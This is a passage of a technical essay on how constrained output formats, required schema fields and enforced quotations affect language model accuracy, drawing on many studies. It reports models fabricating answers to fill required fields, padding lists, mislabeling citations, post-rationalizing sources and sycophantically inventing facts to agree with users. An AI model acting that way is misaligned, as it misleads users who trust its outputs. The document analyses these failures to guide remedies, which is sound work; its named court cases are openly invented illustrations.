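A model reasons differently when it has to write its reasoning inside the constrained output. Many developers put a "reason" field before the "answer" field so that the model can reason first, but the mask then applies to the reasoning as well. On the task with four names, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and gave only its answer in JSON. A format with no room for reasoning can also cause errors. Reddy and colleagues give the example of solving 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 when the output may contain only the answer. The correct answer is 14, but the model wrote 27, the value of 2*x* − 1, apparently because it stopped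 before solving for *x*.

The third premise fails if the rule excludes the correct answer. A list of cases may omit the relevant decision, or the correct answer may be a fraction when the field accepts only whole numbers. The same problem arises in programming. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies how the effect of a constraint depends on how well the permitted programs match the intended ones. When the two sets matched, the constraint helped a small model more than a large one. In the sunlight case, the correct output is that no supporting decision exists, and a model limited to a list of decisions cannot give it.

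### Reasoning freely and constraining the answer

The usual remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary prose and apply the mask only to the final answer. This nearly satisfies the proof's premise about reasoning, because the mask cannot change reasoning the model has already finished.

One way to do this is with two calls, as in Reddy and colleagues' version, Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding. The model first writes a draft with no mask. The second call receives the question and the draft, and writes the final output under the mask. The model then already has an answer to copy and is more likely to choose the required format by itself, so the feasible mass rises. On GSM8K, the share of outputs that were both correct and in the right format rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, only from 80.9% to 83.0% for one with 8 billion, and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one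 with 14 billion.

Lee and colleagues obtained similar results by having models answer freely and then reformat the answer. Compared with answering directly in the required format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and significantly worsened it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it wrote the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11. Many recent models already reason in a scratchpad, which may be partly why some of them lose so little accuracy when they must follow a format.

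A single call can also do both jobs. In an earlier paper, *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, and then switch on the mask. If the trigger is an opening brace, a natural choice for JSON, the model may cut its own reasoning short by using a brace in the middle of a calculation. The researchers largely solved this by using only the token that normally ends the model's text as the trigger. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% when the mask covered the whole output and 77.9% with this method. Gemma 2 9B gained much less, rising from 84.2% to 86.9%.

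Reasoning improves, but the guarantee narrows because the mask no longer covers most of what the model writes. Asked for decisions about stolen sunlight, a model could invent *People v. Solaris* in its reasoning, describe the ruling in detail, and then pick a real case from the list for its final answer. A user who reads the reasoning would still see the invented case, so the system has to hide the reasoning or check it separately. Even if the reasoning is hidden, the model may have chosen the real case because of the invented ruling.

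## Required fields that lead models to invent answers

If the permitted outputs don't include the honest answer, every valid output is false. Suppose a system asks how people reacted to a social media post, but the replies are missing. A model might give "insufficient evidence" a probability of 0.98 and split the other 0.02 among "positive", "negative" and "mixed". If the form accepts only the last three, masking "insufficient evidence" raises their combined probability from 0.02 to 1, so the model fabricates an answer every time instead of 2% of the time.

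The program that receives the form can't detect an invented answer, because the entry is valid. Valid entries are often wrong even when the question has an answer. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models that followed the required format more than 97% of the time still got 17 to 31% of the values wrong.

### Requested and enforced formats

A developer can request a format in the prompt or have the decoder enforce it. If the format is only requested, a model can break it and explain in prose why it can't fill in the fields. Enforcement prevents this unless the format allows such an answer.

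OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to the company's enforced formats, tells developers to mark every field in a schema as required. (A schema is a formal description of the fields and their permitted values.) The guide also warns that the model may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema. It describes a separate channel for refusals, but only for refusals on safety grounds. To let a model leave a field empty, the developer has to permit the value null.

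Required fields can also lead a model to invent answers when it calls a tool, which is a program the model uses by filling in a form. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a developer can force some Claude models to call a tool, and the reply then starts with the completed form, with no reasoning or explanation before it. The newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, do not support forced calls, so they can reply in words if a required detail is missing. Developers can still enforce a fixed format for the reply.

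Some recent products return only probabilities for the choices offered, and these must add up to one. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three of these "decision models", partly on human rights cases where they had to pick which articles of the European Convention had been violated. When none of the choices was correct, two of the models, Jev and Liquid d1, still answered every time, with average confidence ranging from 49 to 87%.

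### PhantomFill

The most direct test of required fields dates from July 2026. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models 40 invented social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe the reaction in one of three formats:

- **Prose.** The model could simply say that it had no replies to read.
- **A form with escape values.** The model could enter "insufficient_evidence" or null in any field.
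- **A form with required fields.** The model had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction.

Any concrete description of the replies was a fabrication, so a program could score the forms without judging their content. A model judge scored the prose. The table shows how often each model fabricated.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
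|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The prompt only requested these formats, so GPT-5.5 could have refused to fill in the required fields. Haiku refused in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. GPT-5.5, for example, reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies that did not exist.

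Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. That is convincing for GPT-5.5, but most of the other models that fabricated in the form also fabricated in prose. Sonnet invented a reaction in 98% of its prose answers, and eight of the nine open models did so in at least 82% of theirs. Haiku fabricated less often with required fields than without them.

Usman proposes two metrics. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of outputs that put concrete values in unanswerable required fields, as in the last column of the table. The Escape Utilization Rate is 100% minus the fabrication rate when escape values are available, which gives 100% for GPT-5.5, 91% for Opus, 42% for Haiku and 10% for Sonnet. Developers also need to know how often a model breaks the format, because a program that expects JSON would treat even Haiku's honest refusals as errors. Only GPT-5.5 with escape values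 avoided both fabrication and broken formats entirely.

A second experiment used 20 support tickets from customers whose phone calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated only when the fields were required, and mostly in fields with a fixed list of options. It had to choose each customer's sentiment from a list that left no room for a disclaimer, and it chose one, such as "frustrated", for all 20. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that text field.

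The three Claude models never fabricated on the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned a small JSON object of its own design with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. So Sonnet invented a crowd's views 90% of the time but never a customer's. Haiku may also vary by task, since Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its guide to tools that Haiku models "may infer missing parameters".

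Usman worked alone, with synthetic inputs in two subject areas and at most 53 trials per result. Chance can't explain the main contrast for GPT-5.5, since the 95% confidence intervals are 0 to 13% for prose and 91 to 100% for required fields. Other results are weaker. An instruction not to infer sentiment made no difference to four of six models when fields were required, but Usman ran only ten trials per model. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

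### Why models leave an escape value unused

Usman then used a decoder to enforce the form on five open models, allowing "insufficient_evidence" or null in every field. In about 200 trials, the models used one of these values 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. A typical output gave the sentiment as positive, listed three themes, quoted an invented reaction and then had "insufficient_evidence" for controversy.

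Usman thinks the models avoid an escape value when choosing it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that these models rarely treat missing replies as a reason to abstain. All five had fabricated in 82 to 100% of their prose answers. Permitting an escape value stops the mask from blocking it, but does not raise the probability the model assigns to it. If a model gives "insufficient_evidence" a probability of 0.01 and the other permitted values a combined 0.99, it will still fabricate 99% of the time.

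Earlier experiments with multiple-choice questions also found that models often fail to choose "none of the above" when it is correct. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models and found that performance fell by 30 to 50% on such questions.

Whether a model objects when all the options are wrong depends on its training and on the prompt. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never objected, but it objected 99% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the right answer might be missing. GPT-4o objected less than 1% of the time even with that hint. Without the hint, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected or gave the true answer 99% of the time, while the version trained on human preferences did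 so 16% of the time. All these models are old, but the results suggest that developers should tell a model when to use an escape value and then measure whether it does.

### Lists with a minimum length

A schema can also require more items than a document contains. In *Padding to k* (October 2026), Barali and Paudel tested eight open models on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and medical case reports. They asked for every item of a given kind, such as every request in an email, and set a minimum of one, three or five items. One email contained a single request. When the minimum was three, Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, an ordinary sentence and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

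The main results cover documents with fewer true items than the minimum of three or five. Models listed too many items 34.5% of the time with no minimum, 55.4% when the prompt showed a minimum and 90.1% when the decoder enforced it. The last figure is high largely because the decoder almost never allowed a shorter list. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced the rate to 51.0%, but it helped some models much more than others. Ministral 3 14B still padded 24.3% of its lists, while the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, padded 89.6%. Ministral also left out more true items when "N/A" was allowed, 29.4% instead of 9.9%.

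Escape values worked better when a document contained no relevant items, the situation closest to the request about stolen sunlight. Enforcing a minimum of one entry raised the share of lists with at least one entry other than "N/A" from 34.9% to 82.4%, and allowing "N/A" lowered it to 30.0%. So open models can use an escape value, at least in this simpler task.

Most of the padding was real text that the models copied from the document and presented as something else, so it was not fabrication in the strict sense. When the prompt showed a minimum, about 47% of the extra entries appeared word for word in the source, so a program that only checked for matching text would have missed them.

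Two common remedies made the problem worse. When a model's list is too short, some software libraries send it back to the model with an error message. When Barali and Paudel did this with Qwen3.5-9B, the share of these lists with too many items rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. Letting the same model reason first raised the share of lists with too many items from 43–47% to 81–83%. Its reasoning usually mentioned that there were too few items, but it padded the list anyway. Telling models that a shorter list was fine removed the effect on average, but they then missed more true items.

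### Reading lists from journals only

A rule about sources can also lead a model to misstate what it knows. In January 2026, Niimi (*Distortion Instead of Hallucination*) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, where many important papers appear at conferences instead. The models had no search tool. The prompt told them to fill in every field and add no explanation, so they could not say they knew too few journal articles.

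With little or no reasoning, 66–75% of the references were real papers that broke the rule because they came from conferences or preprint sites. Reasoning reduced this share to 13–26%, but increased the share of real papers that the models mislabeled as journal articles, from 4.8% to 10.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 6.8% to 12.8% for Gemini. In one case, a model attributed a NeurIPS conference paper to an IEEE journal and invented the volume, issue and page numbers. Entirely invented references rose from 20 to 27 out of 250 for GPT-5.2, which could be chance, and from 15 to 30 for Gemini.

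Niimi presents this as a trade-off between following the rule and giving truthful answers, but reasoning also helped. After subtracting all three kinds of error, the share of references that were apparently genuine journal articles rose with reasoning from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 also gave more references with fully accurate details, but Gemini gave fewer.

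The altered references are more worrying because a search for the title finds a real paper. Niimi suggests a legal equivalent in which a user asks for binding precedent and the model presents a lower court's ruling as a Supreme Court decision.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, found a similar problem with dates. They gave 144 academic questions to four older models without search access, under five sets of instructions, and checked the 17,443 citations against two databases. When the prompt restricted publication dates, usually to the last few years, the share of citations that matched a real work fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. But at most 2.6% of any model's citations broke the date rule.

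The models may have known fewer recent papers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. A more demanding request also doesn't always do harm. Claude Sonnet's share of matching citations rose to 47.5% when it was asked for a broader survey with eight references instead of five.

### Whether obeying a format is sycophancy

This behaviour is better described as fabrication under instruction than as "constraint-based sycophancy", Niimi's term, because many forms contain no view for a model to agree with. In PhantomFill, "positive", "negative" and "mixed" were all valid answers, and no user had said which they expected. The padded lists also look mostly like instruction following, since seven of the eight models shortened their lists when told that fewer items were fine.

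Inventing an answer to fill a required field is closer to sycophancy when the form contains the user's belief. If a user claims that absorbing sunlight is theft, and the form requires a decision that supports this, any entry that satisfies the form also endorses the claim. The required field and the user's opinion need different remedies. Adding an option such as "no supporting decision" does not stop the opinion from influencing the model, and hiding the opinion still leaves the model without that option.

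### Repairing the form

Suppose a search for the sunlight request returns the three decisions invented earlier, none of which supports the user's rule. A developer might write this schema, shown here in simplified form, with every field required:

```text
supporting_decision: "People v. Adams" | "People v. Young" | "Reed v. Lane"
strength_of_support: "strong" | "moderate" | "weak"
```

The model can produce nine valid outputs, and all of them are false. A repaired version might be:

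```text
finding:             "supporting decision found" | "no supporting decision found"
supporting_decision: "People v. Adams" | "People v. Young" | "Reed v. Lane" | null
strength_of_support: "strong" | "moderate" | "weak" | null
contrary_decision:   "People v. Adams" | "People v. Young" | "Reed v. Lane" | null
explanation:         any text
```

The model can now report that it found no support, cite a decision against the rule if the search returned one, and explain that the user's premise appears to be mistaken. The developer should require the next two fields to be null when the model reports "no supporting decision found", so that it can't then name a case. The explanation needs a separate check because it could still contain an invented case.

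Null also makes errors easier to measure. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) counts a filled-in field as a hallucination if the correct value is null, and counts an omission if the model leaves out a field that has an answer. A developer can use the same distinction to test whether a repaired form reduces fabrication or merely makes the model skip questions it could answer.

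The repaired schema guarantees very little if the model fabricates whenever it can. Such a model would never choose null, so it would always name one of the three decisions as support. To enforce abstention, the system has to take the choice away from the model. If a separate check finds that the retrieved passages are insufficient, a program can remove the three names from the allowed values of the supporting_decision field and leave only null. No model could then enter a supporting decision, but the system would also withhold a real one whenever the check wrongly found the passages insufficient.

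## Enforced citations and exact quotations

A closed list can make a model cite a real decision, but the reader still has to search that decision for the passage that supports the claim. A system can shorten the search by requiring an exact quotation with each claim. Software can ensure that the quotation matches the source word for word, but not that it supports the claim or that the model used it to produce the claim.

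### Four properties of a citation

Attribution means linking a statement in an answer to the source it came from. An attribution is sound if the cited source exists, the quoted words appear in it, those words support the statement, and the model relied on them when writing the statement.

The table builds on an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). A system has retrieved two documents. Document 1 contains "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 contains "Berlin has the best night-life". In every row the model correctly answers that the capital is Berlin, but it attaches a different citation each time.

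| Citation | Source exists | Words occur | Words support | Model relied on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 3 | No | – | – | – |
| Document 2: "Berlin is the seat of government" | Yes | No | – | – |
| Document 2: "Berlin has the best night-life" | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Document 1: "The capital of Germany is Berlin", picked to fit an answer from memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Document 1: the same words, which the model used to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

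Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on it. The text is identical in the last two rows, so a reader can't tell those cases apart.

An ordinary program can guarantee that a cited source is in the collection and contains the quoted words, because it only has to compare text. A person or another model has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, because that depends on what the words mean. Whether the model relied on the source depends on what happened inside the model. Researchers can test for this by changing the documents and asking again, but the result does not guarantee anything about the next answer.

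### GopherCite

Enforced quotation goes back to *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), which introduced GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Gopher trained to back each answer with a quotation from a web page. The model writes a claim, a document title and a quotation, separated by special markers. A finite-state machine uses these markers to determine which tokens to allow. It allows any token in the claim, only the titles of the supplied documents in the title, and only tokens that continue a run of text from those documents in the quotation. For example, the model can answer "A Great Dane dog" in its own words, but must then copy a supporting quotation from the article on Scooby-Doo.

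The claim comes before the quotation, so the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

*P*(claim, quotation | question, documents) = *P*(claim | question, documents) × *P*(quotation | claim, question, documents)

The documents can influence the claim because they are in the model's context. But the model picks the quotation after writing the claim, so the quotation cannot correct the claim.

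After a short period of training on good examples, Gopher copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time without the mask. The mask was meant to fix the remaining quarter, but it did not make the model choose better quotations. Before that training, when Gopher wrote its own quotations under the mask, raters found only 20.7% of its answers to a set of everyday questions both plausible and supported. The figure was 42.1% when a program instead quoted the sentences most similar to a finished answer, but that program could also choose among eight attempts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Training on human ratings, combined with picking the best of 16 attempts, raised the figure to 66.9%.

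*PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar gap between copying a quotation exactly and choosing the right one. Its writing assistant added quotations to Wikipedia citations and was scored on how many words these shared with the quotations that human editors had picked. It scored 0.0 out of 100 without enforced copying and 49.3 with it, but quotations chosen at random scored 40.1.

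GopherCite's quotations could also support false answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers. If no web page says that Red Bull does not make wings grow, the model has no quotation to support the true answer.

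The request about stolen sunlight has the same problem. Courts may never have needed to rule that blocking sunlight isn't theft, so it may be easier for a model that must quote something in every answer to support the user's mistake than to correct it. As with a closed list, the system therefore has to accept "no supporting decision found" as an answer, and it can't require a quotation for that answer.

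### Enforcing the quotation or repairing it afterwards

A mask is not the only way to get exact quotations. A program can also let the model write an approximate quotation and then replace it with the nearest passage in the document. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared the two approaches in a framework called FullCite, which requires a document identifier and an exact quotation after every claim. They tested three strategies:

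- **Prompting.** The instructions ask for exact quotations, and nothing enforces them.
- **Enforced decoding.** A finite-state machine permits only the required format and, inside a quotation, only text from the document. If the model gets stuck, it starts again with more random sampling, up to three times, and then declines to answer.
- **Matching afterwards.** A program compares the model's quotation with passages in the cited document and substitutes the most similar one. The overlap, meaning the number of distinct words the two share divided by the number of distinct words in either, has to reach 0.7.

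Matching can help when a model misquotes a word. A document referred to "culturally responsible learning environments", but the model wrote "responsive". Matching found the sentence and restored the original wording, whereas enforced decoding would have rejected the attempt at that word and started again.

Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B answered 580 general questions from ASQA, 678 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 1,519 questions from ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields. The table gives the F1 score for passages, out of 100, which combines the share of cited text that is correct with the share of correct text that is cited.

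| Questions | Model | Prompting | Enforced decoding | Matching afterwards |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASQA | Qwen3-8B | 12.80 | 55.11 | 61.87 |
| ASQA | Gemma 3 12B | 12.42 | 29.99 | 41.80 |
| BioASQ | Qwen3-8B | 6.18 | 17.35 | 24.23 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 12B | 28.84 | 20.76 | 20.90 |
| ExpertQA | Qwen3-8B | 5.56 | 27.23 | 28.44 |
| ExpertQA | Gemma 3 12B | 16.01 | 27.34 | 30.13 |

Matching did at least slightly better than enforced decoding in every comparison, but plain prompting beat both for Gemma on BioASQ. The models found the right document more easily than the right passage. With matching, Qwen scored 80.98 for documents on ASQA and 49.25 on BioASQ, where it scored 58.08 with prompting alone.

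Two older approaches reached higher passage scores than any version of FullCite. One, which writes an answer without citations and then searches the documents for similar sentences, scored 75.07 on ASQA. The other, ReClaim, which trains separate models to write claims and quotations, scored 43.96 on BioASQ with Qwen. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, chose the passages counted as correct for ASQA and ExpertQA, and the researchers then reviewed its choices, so small differences in scores on those two datasets mean little.

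Enforcement made the models cite more often. On yes-or-no biomedical questions, the citation rate rose from 35.6% with prompting to about 90% with either of the stricter strategies. But on ASQA, the system declined to answer 41.7% of questions with matching and 56.6% with enforced decoding, possibly because many of the documents implied the answer without stating it.

Enforcement also did not make the models use the documents more evenly. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, so an even spread would have put 40% of the citations in the first two. The actual share was 81.8% when the researchers only prompted for quotations and 83.9% with enforced decoding. Checking that every quotation is exact would not reveal that the model had made little use of the other three documents.

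### Why models miscopy

Even when a model is copying, it can score another plausible token above the correct next token from the source. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a source margin as the model's score for the next source token minus its score for the strongest alternative. The margin is usually large. Drift happens when it falls slightly below zero in the middle of a passage. In a long random key, for instance, one model wrote a lower-case "p" for a capital "P" but copied the characters around it correctly. Overrun happens when the margin stays slightly above zero past the end of the requested passage, so the model keeps copying.

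A mask can prevent drift, but it doesn't determine where the quotation should begin and end. CopyGen, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, tries to learn this with small networks attached to an unchanged model:

1. **Start.** A program measures how many of the latest output tokens match a continuous run in the source. If the run is long enough, a network decides whether to switch to copying.
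2. **Propose a length.** Another network predicts how many tokens to copy.
3. **Stop.** The model scores each proposed token, and a third network adds a correction to the margin. The system keeps the proposed text up to the first token whose corrected margin is not above zero.

If the right source token scores 0.2 below a rival in the middle of a clause, a correction of +0.5 raises its margin to 0.3, and copying continues. If the next source token scores 0.1 above its rivals at the end of the clause, a correction of −0.4 lowers its margin to −0.3, and copying stops. A fixed correction can't produce both results, because it moves the two margins in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues gained little when they added 1 to every margin.

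They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on contracts, scientific articles, program code and random keys. On average, the share of outputs that exactly matched the requested text rose from 51.9% to 70.3%. A decoder that simply masked everything except continuations of the source averaged 51.6%, no better than the models alone. It scored zero on contracts, where the model had to place each clause inside a JSON string.

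CopyGen offers no guarantee, since the networks can misjudge a boundary and the model can return to ordinary generation. It still did poorly on contracts, averaging only 23.6%. With Qwen3-8B, the gain on contracts disappeared when the researchers trained the networks only on articles and code. Ordinary fine-tuning on the four tasks raised the average much more, to 91.3%, and adding CopyGen brought it to 95.2%. For a developer who can train the model, CopyGen therefore improves accuracy modestly, though it also makes copying much faster.

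### Letting software insert the words

A program can number every sentence in the documents and have the model output only a reference, such as "document 2, sentence 14". Software then looks up the sentence and prints it, so the model cannot change the wording. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, credits Matt Yeung with describing this kind of design under the name "Deterministic Quoting".

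Commercial interfaces now offer enforced citations as a built-in feature. Anthropic's *Citations*, the guide to a feature of its Claude models, explains that software extracts the cited text, which guarantees that each citation points to a valid place in the supplied documents. The system splits documents into sentences, and the model can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones. Developers can also supply their own blocks, which the system does not divide further. Anthropic reports that in its tests the feature was significantly more likely than prompting to cite the most relevant quotations, although this is a company's account of its own product.

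Other interfaces provide weaker guarantees. A citation from Cohere, another model developer, links part of the answer to a document. In an example from Cohere's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*, characters 0 to 16 of the answer, "Emperor penguins", are linked to a short text about penguins. According to the documentation of RubyLLM, a programming library that connects to several providers, citations from file searches may name a file without quoting any passage. The reader then has to search the file for the relevant words.

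For most systems, identifiers seem a better choice than masking or matching. The model has far less to get wrong, and a mask can still limit it to identifiers that exist. The main drawback is reduced flexibility, since the model can't quote half a sentence. According to RubyLLM, developers also can't combine Anthropic's document citations with a required output schema, so a legal tool that needs both might have to make two calls.

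An identifier can still point to the wrong sentence. The software will then insert an irrelevant passage word for word, and the exact quotation may make the citation look more trustworthy than it is.

### Citations chosen after the answer

None of these methods ensures that the model used the quotation to reach its answer, a limitation that Menick and colleagues acknowledged in GopherCite in 2022. Wallat and colleagues describe the problem as post-rationalization, in which the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees. They note that some systems are designed to write an answer first and search for sources afterwards. One such approach scored highest for passages on ASQA in the FullCite comparison. Wallat and colleagues also found that a model post-rationalized up to 57% of its citations even when it wrote them along with the answer.

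Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one of them. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

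The citation moved in 9 to 15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on one based on web pages. This shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage. It doesn't quite show that the answer came from memory, because the model might have used the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. These agents did no better, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. This is to be expected, since a correct answer receives the same reward whether or not the citation is honest.

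van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. Asked for the capital of Uganda, the model was strongly affected by whether "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Its internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", had less influence. The decision to cite can therefore run alongside the production of the answer instead of following from it. The study covers a single small model and very simple questions, so larger models may work differently.

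Changing the facts in the retrieved passages is a more direct test of whether a model relies on them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. A model that still gives the old value has answered from memory instead of using the passages. Across six open models, 1.2 to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

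The rate of answers from memory depends on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. In about a quarter of all cases, the model gave both dates and objected to the source, which does not count as an answer from memory here.

Abbas and colleagues then ran the claims through a standard program for judging whether a passage supports a statement. The program did no better than chance at separating claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. They conclude that checks for support cannot detect whether a model relied on a passage, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That is convincing for ordinary use, but this experiment also showed that the checker was poor. The researchers had removed the old date from every passage, so none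 of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from memory were supported. A program that searched the cited passage for the date would have caught all 35.

Whether the model relied on the passage it quotes matters less to someone who reads the quotation and can judge it. If the passage establishes that Berlin is the capital, it makes little difference where the model got the answer. Reliance matters more when the documents are long or technical and the reader takes the citation on trust. It also matters when the model chooses an answer because the user wanted it, as it might with the request about stolen sunlight, and then searches for text that fits.

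### A genuine quotation that misleads

Suppose the search returns *People v. Adams*, one of the decisions invented earlier, and it contains this passage:

> Whoever keeps sunlight from a neighbour's panels takes that neighbour's property. So the prosecution argued, and we reject the argument.

The model tells the user that courts treat blocking sunlight as theft, and quotes the first sentence. The decision is in the collection and contains the quoted words, and the model may have relied on them. The words support the claim when read alone, but the court held the opposite.

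None of these enforcement methods prevents a model from ending a quotation too early. GopherCite's mask allows a quotation to end after any token. Checking a shortened quotation against the source afterwards still finds an exact match, and an identifier still points to a real sentence. CopyGen was built to find the right place to stop, but it learns this from examples of requested passages, so when a user requests support, it may stop where the supporting text ends. Zhang and colleagues describe a harmless example in which a model asked for a full laboratory procedure stopped after one sentence and left out the next, which described the control cells.

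A check for support also fails if it is given only the quotation. The reward model that scored GopherCite's answers was given only the quotation, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to judge the same text as their human raters. Omissions inside a quotation are even more dangerous, because a rule that tests each fragment separately would let a model turn "this is not theft" into "this is … theft". The examples Menick and colleagues used to prompt Gopher included quotations with an ellipsis in the middle.

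A designer can forbid ellipses and make a paragraph the smallest unit that can be quoted, for instance by supplying paragraphs as the blocks in Anthropic's feature. If a court sets out an argument and rejects it in the same paragraph, the software would then have to print both. Any later check should also receive the text around the quotation. Menick and colleagues suggest adding a second model that searches for quotations that count against the claim. That could help when a court sets out an argument on page 3 and rejects it on page 20, because an exact quotation of the whole paragraph on page 3 would still mislead the reader.

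## Keeping the user's opinion away from the model that answers

Even an exact quotation can support a user's mistake if the model chose it to agree with the user. A system can reduce this risk by hiding the user's opinion from the model that answers. One model call rewrites the user's message as a neutral question, and a second call receives only that question and answers it. The same model can handle both calls if the second starts with a fresh context.

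Telling a model not to be sycophantic leaves the user's opinion in the context and relies on the model to discount it. A rewriter can instead remove the opinion before the question reaches the model that answers. Suppose one user believes that blocking sunlight from solar panels is theft, and another believes that it isn't. If the rewriter turns both messages into the same question, each possible answer is as likely for one user as for the other, however sycophantic the answering model is. This guarantee fails if the two rewritten questions differ, which can happen because the rewriter is usually a language model too. Even when the questions are the same, the answer can be false.

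### System 2 Attention

At Meta, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, proposed an early version of this design. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the tokens in its context, and it tends to give some weight even to irrelevant ones. "System 2" is a psychologist's term for slow, deliberate thought. The method has two steps:

1. **Rewrite.** The model receives the user's message and an instruction to extract the part that is "unbiased and not their opinion". It writes the background and the question under separate headings.
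2. **Answer.** The system discards the original message and gives the model only the rewritten text, with a request to answer in an unbiased way.

The original message can therefore affect the answer only through the rewritten version. In one test, a user asked which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar and guessed Johnny Depp. LLaMA-2-70B-chat congratulated the user and invented a history of Depp's time in the band. When the rewriting step removed the guess, the same model correctly named Keanu Reeves.

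The main experiment used 200 trivia prompts in which the user suggested a right answer, suggested a wrong one or doubted the right one.

| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---:|
| The original message | 62.8% |
| The original message and an instruction to be unbiased | 71.7% |
| The original message and the rewritten one | 74.5% |
| The rewritten message only | 80.3% |
| A question with no opinion in it from the start | 82.0% |

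Adding a clean version of the question helped much less when the opinion remained in the context. The instruction was least effective when the user suggested a wrong answer. The instructed model was then right only 38% of the time, compared with 82% when the question contained no opinion and 92% when the user suggested the right answer. Rewriting the question removed most of the harm from wrong suggestions, but also the benefit of correct ones.

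LLaMA 2 is now very old. These opinions were also easy to remove because each was a separate sentence built from a template, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." Real users often build their opinion into the question.

### Why models struggle to ignore what they have read

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can answer as though it did not know something. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each decision with the one the model made when the description left out the person's race and gender. They measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

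GPT-4.1's average gap was 3.85. Telling it to ignore race and gender increased the gap to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. When the researchers put a redacted description into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version, the gap was still 7.25. A fresh copy of the model that receives only the redacted description has no gap, because it gets the same input as the comparison.

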